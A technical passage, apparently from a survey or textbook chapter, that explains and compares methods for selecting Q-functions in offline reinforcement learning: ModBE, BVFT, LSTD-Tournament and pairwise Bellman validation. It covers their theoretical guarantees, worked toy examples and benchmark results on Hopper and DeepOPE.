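4. If a larger class has a held-out error that is lower by more than a set tolerance at any time step, reject the current class and repeat from step 2 with the next one.
5. If no larger class does, return the current policy.

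The comparison is valid because both regressions use the same targets and so have the same noise floor. Suppose the small class's targets have a noise floor of 1.00 and its Q-functions have a risk of 1.30, so its Bellman error is 0.30. If we trained a larger class from scratch, its own targets might have a noise floor of 1.50 and its risk might be 1.52. The larger class would look worse, although its Bellman error is only 0.02. ModBE instead fits the larger class to the small class's targets. If the risk there is 1.02, the improvement of 0.28 shows that the small class can't represent its own backups well.

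The test is one-sided because it rejects a class only for a clear improvement by a larger one. A tolerance based on two-sided bounds for each held-out error would shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, and the guarantee on lost reward only like $n^{-1/4}$. ModBE's tolerance shrinks like $1/n$, because the difference between two errors on the same targets varies little when both regressions are accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ transitions per time step and $M$ classes, the policy's loss is then at most

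$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{C H^3\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}_{k_*}| + \ln(M^2H/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ measures coverage as before, and $\mathcal{F}_{k_*}$ is the smallest Bellman complete class. Someone who knew the right class in advance would get the same rate. The size of the larger classes does not matter. If no class is complete, a similar bound holds with an added term for how badly a class approximates the backups of functions in the largest class.

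The constant $c$ is about 100 if we follow the proof and the class is large. A network with 45 parameters of 32 bits each has $\ln|\mathcal{F}| \approx 1{,}000$. With $H = 20$ and perfect coverage, guaranteeing a loss of at most 2 out of 20 would take about 20 billion transitions per time step.

The tolerance has the same problem. One of its terms is at least $200H^2\ln|\mathcal{F}|/n$ for the larger class, where $n$ now counts only training transitions. For the tiny network, this term does not fall below the largest possible squared error until $n$ reaches about 200,000, so the test could not reject anything before then. ModBE therefore still depends on a bound on a regression's estimation error. The experiments use $d/n$ instead, where $d$ is the number of features or hidden units.

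### ModBE's simulations

The paper compares ModBE with choosing the class that has the lowest squared TD error on held-out data.

| Problem | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-step decisions with ten actions | Linear models with 15 to 200 features, of which 30 matter | Both methods matched the best class |
| CartPole (balancing a pole), about 1,500 episodes | Networks with 10 to 50,000 hidden units | Both methods were close to the best class |
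| MountainCar (driving out of a valley), 1,000 episodes | The same networks | Both fell short of the best class, but ModBE did better |

None of these problems tests the main advantage of a shared target. In the one-step problem, the target is the reward, so it is already the same for every class. CartPole and MountainCar are deterministic, so squared TD error has no bias there. The paper suggests that imperfect optimization may have made squared TD error unreliable on MountainCar, and it leaves tests in noisier environments to future work.

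### What nested classes exclude

The smaller class must be nested in the complete one because a complete class contains the backups of its own functions, but not necessarily those of other functions. With nesting, the complete class also contains the backups of the smaller class's Q-functions, so if it fails to improve on the smaller class, the smaller class must already be accurate. Without nesting, the complete class might fail to improve because the backup lies outside it, and we could conclude nothing from the comparison.

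Foster and colleagues' two worlds show that no other method can remove the requirement in general. If we treat each candidate as a class with a single function, then in each world one of the two classes is complete, but the lower bound on the number of samples still applies.

ModBE can therefore choose the width of a network, but not its learning rate, its training algorithm or the time to stop training. The 50 networks from one Atari training run all belong to the same class, so ModBE could not choose between them. SBV can compare any Q-functions, however we obtained them. It also uses shared targets, but only in step 4, where it chooses between regressors for one candidate. These regressors don't need to be nested.

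### Later tests and uses

Both methods predate 2025, and no independent replication of SBV's Atari results seems to have appeared since. In 2025, Liu and colleagues adapted the idea behind SBV to choose between models of the environment's dynamics. Such models make the regression easier because each can compute a backup for any Q-function, so a short list of models can also supply the regressors.

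*Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Miyaguchi, 2026) still describes existing value-based methods as lacking a principled way to tune their settings offline. It proposes a different validation score, with a high-probability guarantee for selecting Q-functions. Van der Laan and colleagues group it with methods that multiply the TD errors by test functions and check whether the averages are close to zero. These methods avoid a regression for each candidate, but the user has to choose the test functions. Van der Laan and colleagues' main experiments, from October 2026, include squared TD error but neither SBV nor ModBE, so they don't show whether a carefully tuned regression would have done better than the newer methods.

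## Comparing candidates in pairs without a regression bound

Supervised Bellman Validation fits a regressor for every candidate because squaring a one-step error also squares its noise. If we multiply the error by a fixed function of the state and action instead, the noise averages out and we need no regressor. Several selection methods published since 2021 get such functions from the candidates themselves. Most of these methods evaluate one fixed policy $\pi$, so the candidates are estimates of $Q^\pi$, and we use the selected one to predict the policy's return. To choose between policies, we repeat the selection for each policy and compare the predicted returns.

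### Averages that do not square the noise

For a candidate $Q_i$, let $Y_i = r + \gamma Q_i(s',\pi)$ be the target, where $Q_i(s',\pi)$ is the value that $Q_i$ gives to the action $\pi$ takes in $s'$. Choose a test function $f(s,a)$ without looking at the held-out data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[f\,(Q_i - Y_i)] = \mathbb{E}[f\,(Q_i - \mathcal{B}Q_i)] + \mathbb{E}[f\,(\mathcal{B}Q_i - Y_i)].$$

For a given state and action, $f$ is a constant and $Y_i$ averages to $\mathcal{B}Q_i$, so the last term is zero. The held-out average of $f\,(Q_i - Y_i)$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the first term, which has no noise floor. The first term is zero for $Q^\pi$ whatever the test function $f$ is, but for a wrong candidate it depends on $f$. In the coin game, where half of the logged transitions start in S and a quarter each in W and L, the expected averages are as follows.

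| Test function (values at S, W, L) | True Q-function | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| True Q-function (4.5, 10, 0) | 0 | −7.5 |
| Rival minus true (0, −3, 3) | 0 | 4.5 |

The constant test function misses the rival's errors because they cancel in the average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no test function with a root-mean-square size of 1 can give an average larger than the root Bellman error. Only a multiple of $Q_i - \mathcal{B}Q_i$ reaches this limit, but computing it requires the backup $\mathcal{B}Q_i$, which is unknown. The difficulty is therefore finding good test functions without a regression.

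### BVFT: grouping states by the candidates' values

Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang introduced the batch value-function tournament (BVFT) in 2021. It still averages targets, but it uses the candidates to decide which transitions to average together.

1. For a pair of candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, round the values of both to multiples of a resolution $\epsilon$.
2. Put two logged state-action pairs in the same group if they have the same rounded values under both candidates.
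3. Average the targets of $Q_i$ within each group, and compute the root-mean-square distance between $Q_i$ and these averages.
4. Repeat this with every other $Q_j$. The largest distance is the score of $Q_i$, and the lowest score wins.

If $Q_j$ is the true function, a table with one value per group can represent it up to rounding error, so a table of group averages is a suitable regressor for this comparison. The table's complexity depends on $\epsilon$ and not on the candidates' architecture. With values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, there are about 400 groups, even if each candidate is a network with billions of parameters.

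A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces the rounding error, which is of order $\epsilon$, but leaves fewer transitions in each group. There are about $1/\epsilon^2$ groups, so noise adds a mean squared error of order $1/(\epsilon^2 n)$. This matches the squared rounding error at $\epsilon = n^{-1/4}$, which gives a root-mean-square error of the same order. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data. The guarantee also requires coverage strong enough to rule out examples like Foster and colleagues' two worlds.

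Xie and Jiang's version selects an approximation to $Q^*$, and a variant by Siyuan Zhang and Nan Jiang, BVFT-PE, evaluates a fixed policy. Liu and colleagues give its rate as $n^{-1/4}$ too, and note that users must choose the resolution heuristically. If the resolution is so fine that every group contains one transition, each group's average is that transition's target and the score becomes the squared TD error. This is probably why BVFT mostly performed like squared TD error in Liu and colleagues' experiments with 3,200 transitions.

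### LSTD-Tournament: candidates as test functions

LSTD-Tournament, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses every candidate as a test function. The score of $Q_i$ is

$$\max_k \left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n Q_k(s_t,a_t)\,\big(Q_i(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma Q_i(s'_t,\pi)\big)\right|,$$

and the candidate with the lowest score wins. We only have to evaluate each candidate at the logged pairs and the next states, and then compute one average for every combination of $i$ and $k$.

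The method comes from least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which estimates a Q-function as a weighted sum of given features. Here the features are two candidates, $Q_i$ and $Q_j$. Suppose one of them is the true function. Since its Bellman error is zero, the expected averages with $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ as test functions must both be zero. This gives two linear equations for the two weights, with the matrix

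$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\begin{pmatrix}Q_i\\Q_j\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}Q_i-\gamma Q_i' & Q_j-\gamma Q_j'\end{pmatrix}\right],$$

where $Q'$ stands for $Q(s',\pi)$. If the matrix is invertible, only one pair of weights solves the equations, so the wrong candidate must violate at least one of them.

With $M$ candidates that include the true function $Q_{i^*}$, values between 0 and $V$, and $n$ independent transitions, the predicted return is off by at most

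$$\max_{i\ne i^*}\frac{24V^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is zero when the matrix has no inverse. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$, better than BVFT's, but the constant is large. With $V = 1$, 15 candidates, 3,200 transitions, 95% confidence and $\sigma_{\min} = 0.1$, the bound is about 12, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 45 million transitions.

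### Pairwise Bellman validation: differences as test functions

The third row of the coin-game table suggests a better test function. Let $\Delta_i = Q_i - Q^\pi$ be a candidate's value error. Since $Q^\pi$ equals its own backup, $Q_i - \mathcal{B}Q_i$ equals $\Delta_i$ minus $\gamma$ times its expected value at the next state. Using $\Delta_i$ as the test function therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\,(Q_i - Y_i)] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\,(\Delta_i - \gamma\Delta_i')],$$

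which grows with the square of the value error. We don't know $\Delta_i$, but $Q_i - Q_j$ is equal to it if $Q_j$ is the true function and close to it if $Q_j$ is a good approximation.

Pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), which van der Laan and colleagues published in October 2026, tries all these differences.

1. Add the zero function to the list as an opponent that cannot win.
2. For each candidate $Q_i$ and each opponent $Q_j$, compute $h = Q_i - Q_j$ at the logged pairs and next states.
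3. Compute the pair's score from two held-out averages:

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_t h\,(Q_i - Y_i)\right| - \frac14\left|\frac1n\sum_t h\,(h - \gamma h')\right|.$$

4. Select the candidate whose highest score over all opponents is the lowest.

In the coin game, the true Q-function scores $-1.125$ against the rival and 0 against itself, so its highest score is 0. The rival loses because it scores higher than that against the true function, at $4.5 - 1.125 = 3.375$.

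The subtracted term is a penalty on large differences, needed when no candidate is exactly right. Even the best candidate, $Q_k$, then has some root Bellman error $b$, and a very different opponent could give it a large average. Suppose that every difference $h$ between $Q_k$ and another candidate or the zero function satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[h\,(h-\gamma h')]\big| \ge \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[h^2]$$

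for some $\kappa > 0$. This condition is called coercivity. Against an opponent at root-mean-square distance $t$, the best candidate scores at most $bt - \kappa t^2/4$, which is never more than $b^2/\kappa$. Any other candidate at distance $t$ from the best scores at least $3\kappa t^2/4 - bt$ against it. The winner's highest score can't exceed the best candidate's, so the winner must lie within $2b/\kappa$ of the best candidate.

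With sampling error included, the theorem for $K$ candidates states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|Q_{\hat\imath}-Q^\pi\| \le \|Q_k - Q^\pi\| + \frac{2b}{\kappa} + \frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(12K/\delta)}{n g}},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root-mean-square size over the log's distribution and $g$ is the spectral gap of the process that produced the log, equal to 1 for independent transitions. Without the penalty, van der Laan and colleagues can construct problems with four states and four candidates in which the winner's error is any chosen multiple of the best candidate's.

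### What replaces the size of the network

None of these guarantees contains a parameter count, a smoothness level or an input dimension because, as with the photograph classifier, the candidates are fixed before we look at the held-out data. The guarantees depend only logarithmically on the number of candidates $K$, because we compute at most $K(K+1)$ pairs of averages, or 3,660 pairs for 60 candidates.

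For $K = 60$ candidates and $n = 3{,}200$ independent transitions, the main factor $\sqrt{\ln K/(ng)}$ is 0.036. With a spectral gap of 0.1, as for the patient who switched states with a probability of 5%, it rises to 0.113, because the 3,200 transitions are then equivalent to only 320 independent ones. Including the factor of 12 and 95% confidence in the logarithm raises these values to 0.055 and 0.173. With 6,000 candidates instead of 60, the 0.055 would rise only to 0.067.

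To get error bounds, we still have to multiply these numbers by $C/\kappa$. The constant $C$ depends on how far apart the candidates are and how noisy the one-step errors are. The proof uses a concentration inequality whose universal constant has no stated value. We can therefore calculate how the sampling term changes with more data or more candidates, but not whether 3,200 transitions are enough.

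The other factor, $1/\kappa$, is often large. If the target policy itself generated the log, the theory guarantees only $\kappa = 1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For values between 0 and 1 and $C = 1$, the sampling term at $n = 3{,}200$ is then 5.5, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10 million independent transitions. The sampling term therefore still depends on the horizon, although it no longer depends on the size of the network.

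### Two nearly identical candidates

Candidates from neighbouring iterations of the same training run are often almost the same. This is a problem for LSTD-Tournament's guarantee, because two nearly equal features make the matrix almost singular.

Suppose each state consists of two independent fair coins, $F$ and $G$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and tossed afresh at every step. The expected reward is $F$, so the true Q-function is also $F$. The rival candidate is $F + 0.1G$. Future coins average to zero, so for any discount factor the matrix is

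$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its smallest singular value is about 0.005, so the guarantee is 200 times weaker than with a value of 1. Replacing 0.1 with 0.05 makes the guarantee about four times weaker again, even though the rival is now closer to the truth. For PBV, the difference is $h = 0.1G$, and $\mathbb{E}[h(h-\gamma h')] = \mathbb{E}[h^2] = 0.01$, so $\kappa$ is 1 however close the two candidates are.

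The test functions also differ in how much they scale the noise in the reward. Both methods have to detect an average of 0.01 for the rival. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, LSTD-Tournament's test function, which has size 1, gives a standard error of 0.018 with 3,200 transitions. PBV's test function has size 0.1, so its standard error is 0.0018.

Liu and colleagues' main experiments use a normalized version of LSTD-Tournament. Its test functions are the candidate $Q_i$ and the differences between $Q_i$ and the other candidates, each divided by its own standard deviation in the log. Normalizing solves the problem in the coin example, but it can create another. If two candidates differ by 1 everywhere except in a state that makes up one in 10,000 transitions, a log of 3,200 transitions has a 73% chance of missing that state. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0 in the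 log, so the score is undefined. Van der Laan and colleagues also construct an example in which an underestimated standard deviation makes the normalized method select a poor candidate when a nearly perfect one is available.

### When errors cancel

Coercivity can fail when the log's distribution differs from the target policy's. Suppose room 1 always leads to room 2, and room 2 always leads back to itself. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 at every step, the true value of both rooms is 10. A candidate assigns 11 to room 1 and 12 to room 2. Its difference from its own backup is $1 - 0.9\times 2 = -0.8$ in room 1 and $2 - 0.9\times 2 = 0.2$ in room 2. If a third of the logged transitions start in room 1, using the value error as the test function gives

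$$\tfrac13(1)(-0.8) + \tfrac23(2)(0.2) = 0.$$

The wrong candidate therefore gets a PBV score of 0, the same as the true function, and more data can't separate them. LSTD-Tournament detects the error, because using the true function as the test function gives an average of $-1.33$. For a fixed list of candidates, coercivity is the stronger of the two conditions, but under coercivity the constants in the guarantee need not get worse when candidates are close together.

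In Foster and colleagues' World 1, both conditions fail. The difference between the two candidates is the same in every intermediate state, and its contributions from reachable and unreachable states cancel exactly. This must happen, because otherwise a fixed number of transitions would be enough to find the correct candidate, which their theorem rules out.

Coercivity holds if one step of the target policy, starting from the log's distribution, makes no state-action pair more than $1/\gamma^2$ times as likely as it is in the log. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this allows an increase of only 2%. But the condition is far from necessary, and we can estimate $\kappa$ directly from held-out averages of $h(h-\gamma h')$ and $h^2$ for all pairs of candidates. We cannot estimate the smoothness of an unknown backup in a similar way.

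Importance-weighted PBV does not require coercivity. It multiplies every term in the two averages by a weight $w(s,a)$, which is the discounted frequency of the state-action pair $(s,a)$ under the target policy divided by its frequency in the log. If the policy starts in room 1, the correct weights are 0.3 for room 1 and 1.35 for room 2, and they raise the average for the wrong candidate from 0 to 0.28.

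These weights are unknown too, so van der Laan and colleagues select them with a similar tournament. For the correct weights, the average of $w\,(f - \gamma f')$ over the log equals $1-\gamma$ times the average of $f$ at the start of an episode, for any function $f$. Their method, adjoint PBV, compares two candidate weight functions by testing this equation with the logarithm of their ratio as $f$. It needs bounded weights, good coverage, and an accurate weight function among the candidates. In World 1, for example, the correct weight is 0 in unreachable states, but the log doesn't show which states those are.

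Even with exact weights and unlimited data, the guarantee for importance-weighted PBV allows the winner's error to be

$$1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt\gamma}{1-\sqrt\gamma}}$$

times the best candidate's, which is about 41 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The method so far assumes a fixed policy, but van der Laan and colleagues extend it to an optimal policy that keeps some randomness, controlled by a temperature $\tau$. Their theorem requires all candidates to lie within $\frac{\tau}{2}\ln(1/\gamma)$ of a starting guess, or $0.005\tau$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. To satisfy this without a good guess, they start at a high temperature and lower it in stages. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and a final temperature of 1, the conditions would require at least 135,000 stages, each with fresh validation data. The theory is therefore much less useful for choosing an approximation to $Q^*$ than for evaluating a given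 policy.

### Learning the test function

Miyaguchi presented another approach, the duality-based residual estimator, at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. It searches for the test function that gives the largest average relative to the function's size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, searching over all functions would yield exactly the root Bellman error. The method never divides by less than 1, so very small test functions can't make the ratio unstable.

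In practice, the search has to use a limited class of functions. The guarantee has the form

$$\text{error of the predicted return} \le \rho\,\min_i \sqrt{\mathrm{MSBE}(Q_i)} + \min_\xi\,(\text{bias}_\xi) + O(m^{-1/2}),$$

where $m$ is the sample size, $\rho$ is a constant that depends on the policy, and $\xi$ stands for the settings of the search. The method chooses these settings itself. Compared with LSTD-Tournament, the rate is the same but the comparison is with the candidates' Bellman errors, which makes the result easier to combine with other theory. However, the bias depends on how well the class can approximate the best test function, a multiple of $Q_i - \mathcal{B}Q_i$. The method thus brings back a learning problem much like the backup regression.

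Miyaguchi tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the player slips at random, with an expert, a medium and a random target policy. The selected candidate stayed close to the best one as the number of episodes grew. The experiment was a proof of concept and used no deep networks on images.

### Results on Hopper and DeepOPE

Liu and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They created 15 versions of the simulator with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of noise. Each version gave one candidate, the Q-function that would be correct if that version were the real world. They estimated each of its values from 128 simulated runs, so training errors did not affect the results. The log had 3,200 transitions.

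LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Others sometimes beat it but failed badly when the true environment changed. With five candidates, it also generally did better than methods that had access to the simulators, including a version of Supervised Bellman Validation whose list of regressors contained the exact backup, although Liu and colleagues had expected the extra information to help. They also found that selection was hardest when the candidates differed moderately, because a wrong choice is harmless when candidates are very similar, and very different candidates are easy to tell apart.

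Van der Laan and colleagues reused these candidates and added DeepOPE, a benchmark with four simulated robots, eleven target policies for each and five logs of varying quality. They trained 60 candidates for each of the 220 combinations by fitted Q-evaluation with neural networks. The table shows the average absolute error of the predicted return with 3,200 validation transitions. Hopper errors are in units of return, and DeepOPE errors are fractions of the difference between the best and worst target policies' returns.

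| Method | Hopper, 15 candidates | Hopper, 15 candidates, poor coverage | Hopper, 5 candidates | DeepOPE, 60 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| Importance-weighted PBV | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

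PBV did better than both versions of LSTD-Tournament on all three Hopper groups. The evidence is strongest in the first group, where its error was 0.69 lower than the original version's (95% interval 0.21 to 1.15). With poor coverage, the interval for this difference includes zero.

On DeepOPE, the pairwise methods perform almost equally, and none is accurate. Their errors of about 0.6 are more than half the distance between the best and worst policies, so their estimates would often rank policies wrongly. PBV's error was 0.60 with either 3,200 or 51,200 validation transitions, so the main problem must be the candidates or the coverage, not sampling error in the selection.

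In a second set of experiments, the logging policy picked one of the target policies at random at the start of each episode, so about a tenth of the episodes followed the policy under evaluation. Each experiment had 60 candidates. The DeepOPE column uses a separately collected validation set.

| Method | Hopper, 3,200 transitions | Hopper, 51,200 transitions | DeepOPE, 51,200 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
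| PBV | 16.61 | 16.73 | 0.082 |
| Importance-weighted PBV, $T=5$ | 12.85 | 11.92 | 0.079 |
| Importance-weighted PBV, $T=2$ | 14.51 | 11.25 | 0.077 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 14.55 | 14.64 | 0.103 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original | 16.05 | 16.87 | 0.098 |
| Squared TD error | 99.01 | 98.16 | not listed |

The DeepOPE errors are about seven times smaller than before, though better coverage may have improved the candidates as well as the selection. The order partly reverses on Hopper, where normalized LSTD-Tournament now beats unweighted PBV and importance weighting helps. But the 95% interval for the difference between weighted and unweighted PBV at 3,200 transitions still includes zero.

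Adjoint PBV raises each importance weight to the power $1/T$ to make the weights less extreme. With $T = 5$, a weight of 50 becomes about 2.2 and a weight of 0.01 becomes about 0.4, so the method is close to unweighted PBV. Without this change, its error on the first Hopper group rises from 2.31 to 5.50. More accurate weights did not reliably reduce the error. In direct tests, Adjoint PBV selected more accurate weights than an LSTD-style alternative, but on the first Hopper group the alternative's weights gave an error of 1.90, compared with 2.31 for Adjoint PBV.

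The penalty in PBV protects against a worst case that did not always arise in these problems, and its effects were also mixed. Removing it increased the error from 1.78 to 2.15 in the first Hopper group, but reduced it slightly on DeepOPE and from 16.61 to 15.60 on Hopper in the second set of experiments.

The inputs in all these experiments are short lists of numbers such as joint angles and velocities. Zhang and Jiang tested BVFT on Atari games in 2021, but no published test of LSTD-Tournament or PBV on images seems to exist. Both methods could be run on images, since they use only the candidates' outputs. Comparing the 100 Atari networks of Zitovsky and colleagues would require 10,100 pairs of averages per log, which is far less computation than training 100 regressors. But replay data violate the stationarity that PBV's theorem assumes, and we don't know whether coercivity holds for such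 data.

### Why the winner's score is not a certificate

The guarantees for these methods are oracle inequalities, so they bound the selected candidate's error only relative to the best candidate's error, which we don't know. The scores can't certify that the error is small either, because they depend on the other candidates in the list. In the coin game, the rival's PBV score was 3.375. If we remove the true Q-function from the list, the rival is compared only with itself and the zero function, and its scores are 0 and $-0.625$. Its highest score is now 0, the same as the true function's was, but its Bellman error is still 4.5.

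Held-out averages can prove that a candidate is bad, because dividing the absolute value of the expected average by the root-mean-square size of the test function gives a lower bound on the root Bellman error. In the coin game, using the difference between the candidates as the test function gives a bound of $4.5/\sqrt{4.5} \approx 2.12$, which is the rival's exact root Bellman error. An upper bound would require a test function guaranteed to reveal the largest error, which again means estimating $Q_i - \mathcal{B}Q_i$.

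Another approach is to bound the return directly. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires the Bellman equation to hold only along a set of test functions, and derives confidence intervals for a policy's return. A hospital would learn more from such an interval than from a tournament score, but the user still has to choose the test functions.
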